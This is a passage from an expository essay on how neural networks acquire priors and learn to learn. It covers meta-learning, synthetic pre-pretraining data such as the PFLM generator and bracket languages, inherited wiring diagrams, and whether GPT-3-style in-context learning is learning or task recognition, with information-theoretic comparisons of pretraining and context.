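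Then they discarded the copy. This procedure, called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), prepares a network to do better on its next task after training on it, whereas ordinary training improves the network at its current task.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network with the distilled prior on 56 formal languages that they had kept out of its training. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian program that searches through explicit rules, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The network with the prior took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

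The prior helped much less with English. The researchers trained both networks on 8.5 million words parents had spoken to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between. The network with the prior scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The largest gain came when small networks trained on about 270,000 words, a thirty-second of the text, and scored 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. On grammar, the prior mainly helped with repeated structures, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without such sentences, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2% on one of the tests.

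McCoy and Griffiths call their method prior-training to distinguish it from pretraining. They describe pretraining as learning, because it gives a network information that is useful for a later task, and prior-training as learning to learn. They illustrate the difference by comparing the 21-kilobyte Python file that generated all their prior-training data with a typical pretraining collection, which holds hundreds of gigabytes of web text and is about ten million times the size of the file.

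Ordinary pretraining, using next-token prediction on the same 25,000 languages pooled into one collection, worked substantially worse than MAML. Both methods used strings from the same file, so the size of a data source can at most limit how much prior a network gets from it.

Their network may not have acquired a preference for simplicity. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, repeated the experiment with 5,000 languages and varied how often training drew on simple or complex ones. Networks that practised mostly on complex languages did as well as the others. If they had acquired a preference for complexity, it should have led them to the wrong rules. The researchers then used one language at a time, reassigning its symbols in each round so that the network couldn't memorize them. A single language could help as much as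 all 5,000 if it forced the network to develop something useful, such as a way of counting. For example, the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on requires counting because the number of Bs must match the number of As. When they switched to a type of network that can't learn to count in this way, the benefit disappeared.

On this evidence, the network inherited something closer to a few reusable mechanisms, such as counting, than to a set of beliefs about which languages are likely. That would also explain the modest results on English, where counting rarely helps much.

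### A new language for every sequence

McCoy and Griffiths still had to train their network's weights on English, a step that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich skipped. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM), released in October 2026, has 300 million weights and was trained on 150 billion synthetic tokens. Each token is one byte, enough for one English letter. The model was then given real text with its weights frozen, so it could learn only from its context.

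The generator builds small random machines. Each has between 8 and 32 nodes, and each node holds a number between −1 and 1. At every step, a node computes a new number from those of a few other nodes. It uses a formula drawn at random from six families, which include polynomials, decision trees and tiny neural networks, and adds a little noise. The generator then forms the next byte from the first eight nodes, recording one bit for each according to whether its number is in the upper or lower half of the range.

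The remaining nodes never appear in the output, but they affect later bytes, acting as a hidden memory. Some nodes change only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, which makes bytes depend on much earlier bytes, as words in a real text depend on much earlier words. Making every node change at every step reduced these long-range dependencies by 18%.

The generator builds a new machine for each sequence and never uses it again, so memorizing a sequence is useless. The network can reduce its errors only by working out, from the bytes so far, what kind of machine is producing them. The best possible prediction averages over all the machines it could be:

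$$p(\text{next byte} \mid \text{bytes so far}) = \sum_{\ell} p(\text{next byte} \mid \ell, \text{bytes so far}) \; p(\ell \mid \text{bytes so far})$$

Here $\ell$ stands for one machine, or "language". (Strictly, the sum is an integral.) The coin player from the introduction would make a forecast the same way. After five heads, the player assigns a probability of 0.538 to the trick coin, so the best forecast for another head is 0.538 × 0.8 + 0.462 × 0.5, or about 0.66. The noise in the machines gives every possible sequence of bytes some small probability, so the formula also gives a forecast for English.

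PFLM trains by ordinary next-token prediction, without the copying and testing of MAML, but it still learns to learn. So whether a network merely learns or learns to learn depends on the training data as well as the training rule, because the data determine whether remembering anything from one sequence helps it predict later ones.

### What PFLM can do with real text

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave PFLM Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 byte values needs 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, PFLM needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, roughly as many as a child hears in a week at 30,000 words a day. PFLM also processed the text only once, while the best BabyLM entries made hundreds of passes over theirs.

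The figures for different languages aren't directly comparable. A character takes one byte in English, two in Arabic and three in the other four languages, and the second and third bytes are often easy to guess, so English is probably near the top of the range.

The researchers compared PFLM with three standard compression methods on six other kinds of data. Like PFLM, these methods start with no information about the data. The table gives bits per byte, averaged over stretches of about half a million bytes.

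| Data | Best standard method | PFLM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1.82 | 1.54 | 15% |
| Molecules | 0.95 | 0.82 | 14% |
| Proteins | 4.13 | 3.89 | 6% |
| DNA | 1.99 | 1.94 | 3% |
| Piano music | 2.99 | 2.63 | 12% |
| Speech | 4.90 | 4.18 | 15% |

PFLM did better every time, which is impressive for a network that had never seen any such data. But the margins are moderate, and a compression program can make a file smaller without having learned the language it is written in. Much of the compression on Wikipedia could come from spelling and repeated phrases. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich report no tests of grammar or meaning.

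Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that PFLM still predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens, though they don't quantify the gap. Large models trained on text usually need less than 1 bit per byte for English. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) trained a network with only 690,000 weights on 10,000 Wikipedia documents, and its perplexity of 5.6 per byte works out to about 2.5 bits. The test texts differ, but PFLM probably falls between these two on English, possibly nearer to the tiny network. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich think context length is the main obstacle, since PFLM can't use more than a million bytes. They suggest applying the method to languages with little written text, or training on synthetic sequences and real text together.

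PFLM also learns some tasks slowly. After 8,192 examples of comparing two three-digit numbers, it identified the larger one 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. It predicted some mathematical sequences very well but made no progress on the binary digits of π, even though a short program can produce them.

### Brackets before English

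Other researchers first train a network briefly on artificial data, a step they call pre-pretraining, and then pretrain it on text in the usual way. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets for this step in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. In their most useful bracket language, every bracket that opens must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}.

A network with a billion weights was trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A second copy, trained first on about 30 million bracket tokens and then on web text, reached the same prediction error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, a saving of 33%. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

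Training first on random strings made the networks worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. How often brackets follow one another doesn't fully explain it either, because sequences that matched those frequencies but ignored the rule helped less than real bracket strings. Too much bracket training also did harm. To see what carried over, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the network's attention heads (the parts that look back at earlier tokens) that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the network did much better with only those heads than with a random half.

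The bracket rule fits in a sentence and contains almost no information about English, yet it replaced a third of the text. So, at least in this short run with a small network, a good part of the text had been training the network in something that wasn't specific to English. On the mixed reading of pretraining, that part would count as prior knowledge. Later studies have conflicting results on how far this finding extends.

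### Whether the savings last

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested networks with up to 7 billion weights on as many as 100 billion tokens of text. Training on brackets before text raised the average score on ten standard tests by 1.3 points for networks with 3 billion weights and by 0.6 points for the largest. On one mixture of text, a 3-billion-weight network that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion, so the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens.

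That figure corresponds to a small difference in score, because the ordinary network's score rose by only about 1.2 points over those 21 billion tokens.

The researchers also found that the benefit wasn't in grammar. They compared 12 combinations of network size and text. The average test score rose steadily in 10 of them, but the score on BLiMP, the grammar test used in BabyLM, rose steadily in only one. All 12 networks got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text.

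The tasks the networks practised explain this pattern. One group started with cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. These have no grammar, but predicting the next grid requires looking up the right cell in the previous one, and they helped about as much as brackets. Another group practised removing duplicates from a list, which requires remembering which symbols have appeared but not where, and its scores fell by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful tasks teach a network to find a particular item far back in its context. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that after training on brackets, a network's accuracy at recalling an item from a long context rose from 10% to 98%.

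Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues are more skeptical in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). They repeated an earlier experiment in which a network trains on data from cellular automata before language, and perplexity improved by 5.4%. When they changed the size of the random starting weights, the network trained only on language improved by 9.0% and the gap between the two networks disappeared. The artificial data had apparently been making up for a poor choice of starting weights.

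Training first on brackets and cellular automata still helped networks with good starting weights when they then trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, about as many as the words a child hears. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When the artificial data took computing time away from text, it never reduced the prediction error, even if the network would otherwise have reread the same 100 million tokens.

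The first of these results follows from a simple Bayesian argument. In the coin example, the player with the better starting bag stayed five flips ahead, however many followed. A prior equivalent to tens of millions of tokens would likewise make a big difference to a child and almost none to a model that reads trillions. The savings that Yamaguchi and colleagues report don't fit this pattern, since they are far larger in the longer runs. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting weights as Stern and colleagues did, and they measured test scores, while Stern and colleagues relied mainly on prediction error. Someone needs to run the larger experiment with the better starting weights.

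Stern and colleagues also found that their networks began to forget the artificial data as soon as training switched to English. Mixing a little artificial data into every batch prevented this but didn't significantly improve the networks' English. The researchers think the useful habits probably fade along with the memory, but a network could forget how brackets work and keep the ability to look things up.

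### Inheriting a wiring diagram

Two other studies imitate evolution more directly by passing something from one generation of networks to the next. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) trained a network with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens of web text. They deleted the weakest fifth of its connections and kept only whether each remaining weight was positive or negative. The next generation started from this wiring diagram and trained on the same text. After six generations, about a quarter of the connections were left.

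A new network with this wiring then learned from 100 million tokens it hadn't seen before. It predicted text better than both an ordinary network with all its connections and a network with equally sparse but random wiring. A larger network of the same kind, which kept 109 million of its 417 million connections, did about as well after learning from 100 million tokens as an ordinary 124-million-weight network did after learning from all 4 billion.

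We can calculate how much such a diagram can hold. Each of the 124 million places has no connection with probability 0.75, a positive one with probability 0.125, or a negative one with probability 0.125. That takes

$$0.75 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} + 2 \times 0.125 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.125} \approx 1.06 \text{ bits}$$

per place, or about 16 megabytes in all. This is small enough to fit in a human genome many times over. It is also quite large enough to hold information about English, and the wiring did come from English text. A child's genes contain no English. To find out whether the networks inherited a way of learning or some of the language itself, researchers could derive the wiring from one language and test it on another.

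Kotar and Tuckute call the work preliminary and don't claim to reproduce evolution, which never started with a fully connected brain and pruned it over generations. The compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues performed well before training but learned no faster. Kotar and Tuckute's wiring diagram instead made learning faster.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) evolved neural networks without letting them pass on what they learned. They trained each network in a population for a short time and selected the ones that did best. The next generation inherited the weights that the winners had before training, with small random changes. One task was to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. After 4,000 generations, the networks still did poorly on this task before training, but they learned it in 148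 rounds of training, compared with 1,597 for networks that started from random weights. Testing what the evolved networks could do before training would have shown no sign of a prior.

The journal eLife published the study with comments from two reviewers, who raise serious doubts. One reviewer thinks it implausible that evolution could pass on a full set of weights. That reviewer also wanted a comparison in which networks alternate between brief training and random changes, without selection, to test whether selection was responsible for the result. The networks also evolved on the same task they were tested on, whereas evolution would have to prepare an animal for many tasks. The other reviewer considers the method a rediscovery of existing ones, very close to MAML. These objections don't undermine the tenfold speedup itself, but they make it weak evidence about evolution.

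### Counting tokens and counting information

PFLM's 150 billion tokens correspond to about 30 billion English words, or 300 times what a 13-year-old has heard. PFLM is a very poor learner if we count all these tokens as experience, but they contain very little information.

In Chollet's notation, $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s$. One program can print all of PFLM's training data if it has the seed, a number that determines every "random" choice. So, apart from a small constant,

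$$H(\text{training data}) \leq H(\text{generator}) + H(\text{seed})$$

Suppose the generator takes up 100 kilobytes, an invented figure that is probably too high. Its output fills 150 gigabytes but contains little more than 100 kilobytes of information, and a network can't learn more about English from the data than the data contain. By contrast, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would still fill about 16 terabytes when compressed to 1 bit per byte, and most of that information is about real languages and the world.

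The table compares the most that each kind of starting point could carry over from its training data.

| Starting point | Training data | Most it could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and Griffiths's network | Strings from 25,000 formal languages | about 21 kilobytes |
| PFLM | 150 billion synthetic bytes | the length of its generator |
| Kotar and Tuckute's wiring diagram | 4 billion tokens of web text | about 16 megabytes |
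| Ordinary model with 70 billion weights | Trillions of tokens of text | 140 gigabytes |

A token count is therefore a poor measure of how much prior a network has received. PFLM trained on almost 40 times as many tokens as Kotar and Tuckute's text collection contained, but it could have inherited far less prior than their networks did. Its token count does show how much practice the training method needs. A network can need billions of tokens to absorb a few kilobytes of useful information, like the learner that kept 1% of what it saw.

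Information isn't a complete measure either. It ignores computation, so it treats a short program as equivalent to everything the program could eventually produce.

### What the designers supplied

All of these networks began with human help. McCoy and Griffiths took the basic plan of their prior from an earlier Bayesian model, but 94% of the languages they drew from that model contained only one string. They therefore replaced its operations with others that produce more interesting languages. One new operation repeats a pattern any number of times, and their network was better at repeated structures in English. Another keeps two parts of a string synchronized, and the network had a stronger tendency to predict that a sentence it had just read would appear again.

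Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich included slowly changing nodes to imitate the long-range dependencies in real text, and chose the generator's final settings by checking which ones worked best on natural language. Real text therefore helped shape PFLM's prior, even though PFLM never trained on it. The final choice of settings added very little information, since picking the best of 1,000 conveys at most 10 bits. The design as a whole conveys more, because the researchers could draw on what linguists and engineers have learned about text.

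In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write a generator of artificial data. They trained a small network on the generator's output and then on real text, and kept each new generator if the network improved. Before each rewrite, they gave Claude the results and a 300-byte sample of the real text. After ten rounds, networks trained first on the generator's data had a perplexity of 5.28 on Wikipedia, compared with 5.47 for a generator written by hand and 5.60 for no artificial data. The advantage over other generators shrank as the networks trained on more real text.

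Claude had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so its pretraining helped shape the small network's prior. A checking program rejected any English words in the generator, but the generator could still contain what Claude had learned about how text is organized. Anything passed on this way had to fit into the generator's code, so the length of that code limits how much the small network could inherit, whether a person or a model wrote it. But the length doesn't account for all the reading that made the code possible.

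## GPT-3 and learning inside the prompt

PFLM's designers generated a new artificial language for every training sequence, so the network could do well only by learning from its context. OpenAI instead trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to predict ordinary text, and it still became able to learn some tasks from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described this as one learning process nested inside another.

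### The outer loop and the inner loop

Pretraining is the outer loop, and it gives the model a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, called in-context learning, the model uses those skills to adapt to the task in a prompt or to recognize it from pretraining.

Next-token prediction can produce an inner loop without anyone planning it. Suppose a web page lists misspelled words, each followed by its correction. A network that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the later corrections better than one that treats every line as new. Training therefore favors weights that can pick up a pattern partway through a document. A user can then use this ability by writing a prompt that looks like such a list.

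Brown and colleagues chose terms that fit both a model that learns new tasks from scratch and one that only recognizes tasks from its training. They said they didn't know where GPT-3 fell between the two, and that its position probably varied by task.

### What examples did for GPT-3

The team trained eight models, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. They tested each model with an instruction and no examples, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token context, usually 10 to 100.

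| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions almost tripled when the prompt included examples, but examples about other questions can't have supplied the missing facts. GPT-3 must already have had those facts in its weights, and the examples helped it produce them in the expected form. On LAMBADA, the examples mostly showed that the answer should be exactly one word.

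Across 42 tests, larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. The format used for LAMBADA lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by 10%. All eight models had trained on the same number of tokens, so the number of pretraining tokens can't explain why some learned more from a prompt than others.

The best evidence of new learning came from tasks that involved unscrambling words. With 100 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could remove stray punctuation from a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", 66.9% of the time. It solved 40.2% of anagrams that kept the first two and last two letters in place, and 15.1% of those that kept only the first and last. It couldn't restore a word spelled backwards. With one example, its scores fell by half or more, and with none it rarely succeeded at any of the tasks. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model seemed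 to learn the tasks from the prompt, since such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text.

It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-3 learned the rule from the prompt, but it didn't learn the words there. Unscrambling "criroptuon" requires already knowing the word "corruption".

These results are from 2020, and later models need less help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in-context learning first appeared at around 100 billion weights and that the threshold has kept shrinking. Contexts have grown from about two thousand tokens to a million. Knoche describes a model that learns an unfamiliar notation from a single example, which would have been unusual for GPT-3. DeepSeek was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, 110 times GPT-3's total.

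### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start with a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", for which GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In their account, every document in the pretraining text follows a hidden concept, such as a short biography's usual order of name, nationality and occupation. A network has to infer this concept from the first few sentences to predict the document well, and it does the same with a prompt.

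The prediction is a weighted average like PFLM's, with concepts in place of random machines. As examples accumulate, one concept takes over. If $\theta^*$ is the right concept, $\theta$ a wrong one and $n$ the number of examples, then roughly

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} \approx \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)} \, e^{-nd}$$

where $d$ measures how much better the right concept accounts for each example. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the task is nationalities and 99% that it is occupations, and each example is 20 times as probable if the task is nationalities. Three examples multiply the odds by 8,000, which raises the 1% to almost 99%.

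A prompt made of several examples may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a real biography wouldn't do. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept if each example provides more information about it than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. The proof also assumes that the right concept was among the concepts in the pretraining data.

They then trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in total, generated from only five concepts. The networks learned from their prompts and did better with more examples, but they failed when the prompts followed concepts absent from pretraining. They also failed when pretraining had included only one concept, because it then gave them no practice at inferring which concept a text follows.

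Choosing a task takes very little information. Picking one of five concepts takes at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, and picking one of a million equally likely ones takes about 20. A few short examples can supply that much, so it isn't surprising that a model can do it quickly. Similarly, a doctor who recognizes measles from two symptoms is relying on medicine learned earlier. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reach a similar conclusion by a different mathematical route in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They find that if pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

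The difference between choosing and learning depends on how many candidates there are. PFLM chooses among an unlimited number of machines, almost none of which it has encountered. Choosing one line from all possible lines is the same as fitting a line to data. The Bayesian account therefore doesn't settle whether a model learns from its prompt unless we also know whether its candidates are limited to the tasks it was trained on.

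Language models may not be properly Bayesian in any case. The coin player who gives the trick coin a probability of 0.538 expects a head with probability 0.66. One more flip will change that forecast to about 0.70 after a head or 0.60 after a tail, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.66. A Bayesian's current forecast must always equal the average of its possible next forecasts in this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate this requirement. The order of the flips also makes no difference to the coin player, but reordering four examples changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' own networks by 10 to 40 percentage points.

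### Running a learning procedure

A model could also contain a general procedure for learning from data and apply it to whatever is in the prompt. Researchers have mostly studied this with simple regression problems. They train a network on sequences of number pairs, $x$ and $y$, generating each sequence from a different line. The network then has to predict $y$ for a new $x$.

Gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, can solve this problem too. Suppose the rule is $y = wx$ and the learner starts with $w = 0$. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with step size $\eta$, gives

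$$w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction for a new } x \text{ is} \qquad \eta \sum_i y_i \, (x_i x)$$

With the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a step size of 0.2, $w$ becomes 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3, the correct value, and the prediction for $x = 4$ is 12. The second formula compares the new input with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier outputs, weighting each by how closely its input matches. A simple attention head does almost exactly this with earlier tokens. So a network with frozen weights can carry out a step of learning as part of its ordinary arithmetic, and additional layers can carry out more steps.

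In his interview with Patel, Karpathy recalled a study that found signs of gradient descent in trained networks. He thought the researchers had also set a network's weights by hand to make it perform the procedure. *AutoElicit* also reports that networks trained on such problems make predictions very close to those of gradient descent. Karpathy thinks language models may do something similar, but he stressed that nobody knows.

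*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result about transformer blocks, the basic units of most language models. A block that processes a context gives the same output as it would without that context if its weights were slightly different, so reading a prompt is mathematically equivalent to a small, temporary change to the weights. This doesn't show that the change is useful, since a misleading prompt would also be equivalent to some change in the weights.

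According to *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 inferred a line from examples as well as a standard Bayesian method did. When a prompt contained several such problems, it did better on the last than on the first, apparently because it had adapted to the kind of line that kept coming up. The early problems were experience while GPT-3 was solving them and had become part of its prior by the time it reached the last one.

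The specially trained regression networks are weaker evidence about language models. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers trained those networks explicitly to learn from examples, and that the networks do badly on anything else. One trained on straight lines and cosine curves failed on problems that combined the two. These experiments show that a network can run a learning procedure, but not that training on web text produces one.

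### Random and flipped labels

One way to tell recognition from learning is to put wrong answers in the prompt. Suppose the examples are film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" at random. A model that learns the task from these examples should do no better than guessing, while one that only needs to recognize the task should do almost as well as with correct labels, because the examples still show that the task is judging reviews.

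Min and colleagues ran this test in a 2022 study, which is included in the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). Random labels barely lowered the models' scores on a range of classification tasks. So for familiar tasks, the examples had mostly indicated what kind of question and answer the task involved.

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the prompt consistently calls good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models ignored the flipped labels and kept using the words in their usual sense, while large models could follow the prompt. This shows that large models use the information in the labels, but not that they can build a new skill. They could already judge reviews and only had to work out that the labels were reversed, which is about one bit of information. Even that may be difficult,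 since *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) cites later work in which in-context learning struggled to overcome what models had absorbed in pretraining.

Examples can also work by bringing out text a model has memorized. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that adding examples from a dataset usually made models reproduce more of that dataset from memory. The text of the examples mattered more for this than their labels. When examples improved a model's score, the improvement correlated very strongly with how much memorized data surfaced. This is a good reason to distrust results on old public tests, which may well be in the training text, but it has little bearing on newly invented tasks.

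### How many tasks a model needs

The networks that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts couldn't handle new ones. Raventós and colleagues studied how this changes with the number of training tasks, in regression experiments that *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) discusses. When pretraining contained few distinct tasks, the network treated a new problem as if it had to be one of them. Beyond a certain number of tasks, it began to solve new problems about as well as a method that considers every possible line.

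A likely reason is that a network can store a short list of tasks, but as the list grows, a general procedure takes up less room and predicts just as well. Goodale and colleagues' results with a single formal language suggest that the number of tasks matters less than whether the network can succeed by memorizing them.

Nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, where a recipe, a court ruling and a list of football scores could each be one task or several hundred. The distribution of tasks also matters. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) find that giving more weight to rare and extreme cases in pretraining helps a model choose the right task when a prompt is unusual, but makes it generalize less well from a small number of examples. A model's sample efficiency inside the prompt therefore depends partly on what its developers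 put in the pretraining text, as we would expect if pretraining supplies a prior.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

A more direct approach is to use tasks that a model is unlikely to know. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested four models from around the time of GPT-4 on nine tasks that involved as little natural language as possible. It collected 1.89 million predictions from each model, using prompts with up to 100 examples. For five of the tasks, the table gives the best average score across the models and the best score from older machine-learning methods such as decision trees. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a learner that had mastered a task would score about 95%.

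| Task | Language models | Older methods |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Decide whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |
| Check the result of adding and removing items | 73% | 72% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |

The best average accuracy usually required 50 to 100 examples, far more than the "few" that people associate with in-context learning. Accuracy fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the models wrote out their reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it.

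That conclusion is a little harsh. The older methods trained on 2,000 examples, at least 20 times as many as any prompt contained, so the models were more sample-efficient than the scores suggest. De Wynter's definition of learning is also stricter than the usual textbook one, because it requires success on data unlike the examples. The study also left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better.

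Two other results from the study help to separate recognition from learning. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models started badly but nearly caught up once they had enough examples, so they must have been getting the task from the examples. But some of the improvement came from putting answers in the right format. On a yes-or-no question about mazes, with no instructions, the average score rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. The 9% was well below the score of about 50% expected from guessing, mainly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

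Breslow and colleagues went further from familiar text by testing Evo2, a family of models trained on DNA instead of language. They wrote 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing it or flipping every bit, and replaced 0 and 1 with randomly chosen DNA letters. Each prompt contained 1 to 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models were right more than 40% of the time. Qwen3, a language model given the same puzzles in digits, reached about 35%. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled.

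DNA contains no logic puzzles, so Evo2 almost certainly did not recognize these from its training, and Breslow and colleagues conclude that it learned them from the prompt. It may have had some relevant practice, though, since genomes contain many repeated and slightly altered stretches. It also learned slowly. After 128 examples, enough to cover half of the 256 possible eight-bit strings, Evo2 still got most of the answers wrong.

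When the rule was simply to copy the string, Qwen3 succeeded 12.5% of the time, though it copies strings easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples in the usual way. A learner with a fully general procedure would not depend so much on how the examples are formatted.

### Which tokens to count

If a prompt only selects a skill, the model learned that skill in pretraining, and the relevant experience is the pretraining text it learned from. Counting only the three examples about nationalities would be like counting only the two symptoms as the doctor's experience. In Chollet's formula, generalization difficulty is then close to zero, so the model's speed adds little to its score.

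If the model builds a new skill from the prompt, the examples are the experience behind that skill. In that case, pretraining contributed the ability to learn from examples, which is closer to Chollet's meta-learning prior. Counting only the examples as experience greatly reduces the total, because GPT-3's examples of scrambled words had to fit into 2,048 tokens, while its pretraining text was about 150 million times that length.

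Most real tasks fall between these extremes. In the scrambled-word puzzles, the rule came from the prompt and the vocabulary from pretraining. A person who solves the same puzzles also relies on years of English, so a fair comparison would count earlier exposure to English for both or for neither. Brown and colleagues similarly noted that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch and what they learn from earlier demonstrations.

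*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that a task can also be new in one loop and old in the other. The machine behind each sequence is new to PFLM's inner loop, but for the outer loop it is another example of a familiar type. Pretraining is prior knowledge if we count experience from the start of the inner loop, and experience if we count from the start of the outer loop.

### Seven hundredths of a bit

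Patel suggested to Karpathy that the two loops differ in how much a model takes in from each token. His example was the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each:

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16 \text{ bits}}{15 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits per token}$$

When the model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token, known as the KV cache, and uses them to process later tokens. The cache takes up 320 kilobytes per token, or about 2.6 million bits. Patel calculated that the model takes in 35 million times as much information from a token in its context as from one in pretraining, and wondered whether this could explain why in-context learning seems more intelligent.

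The arithmetic is right, but the 320 kilobytes measure storage, not information gained. The cache can be reproduced exactly from the tokens and the weights, so it contains no information that isn't already in them. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next provides at most 17 bits. The cache uses more than 150,000 bits of storage for each of those bits. A network with twice as many layers of the same kind would store twice as much per token without receiving any more information from the prompt.

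The figure of 0.07 bits is the capacity of the weights divided by the length of the training text, so it doesn't measure learning either. If Meta had stopped training after 1.5 trillion tokens, the figure would have been 0.7, though the model would have learned less.

A better comparison is the share of the available information that each process keeps. A good model needs up to about 4 bits to encode a typical token of English, given the text before it. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens contain about 60 trillion bits, and the weights can hold only 1.1 trillion, or about 2%. The whole text remains available in the context. The gap is then a factor of about 50 instead of 35 million, which is still large and makes the invented learner that kept 1% of what it saw look fairly realistic.

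Karpathy drew a more modest conclusion from Patel's figures. He called the knowledge in a model's weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text, and compared the context to working memory. A model asked about a book it was trained on will be roughly right, he said, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its context. The difference is in access to the text. A student with an open textbook also answers better than one who read it a year ago, but may not have learned more from it.

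### Learning that ends with the session

Whatever a model learns from a prompt normally disappears when the session ends, because the weights haven't changed. Karpathy listed the ability to retain what they learn among the main things missing from the AI agents of October 2025. He said you can't just tell them something and expect them to remember it.

Forgetting a skill doesn't change how much data it took to learn. Someone with severe amnesia who learns a card game in ten minutes still needed only ten minutes, even if they forget the game by morning. But forgetting matters over a longer period. If a model has to read a 500-word page of instructions at the start of each of 100 sessions, it reads 50,000 words, while a person might read the page once. A version of Chollet's measure for lifelong learning could count information again if the learner forgot it, as his formula already does if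 the learner missed it.

Longer contexts postpone the problem. In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that models are very good at learning within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the demands of running them. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or what a person hears in 25 days at 30,000 words a day. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million-token cache would take up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights of the Llama model in Patel's example.

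A model may also stop learning long before its context is full. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on formal languages with up to 1,536 examples, or about 77,000 tokens. Most of the models, including those with long contexts, eventually stopped improving with further examples, though some may have had little left to learn.

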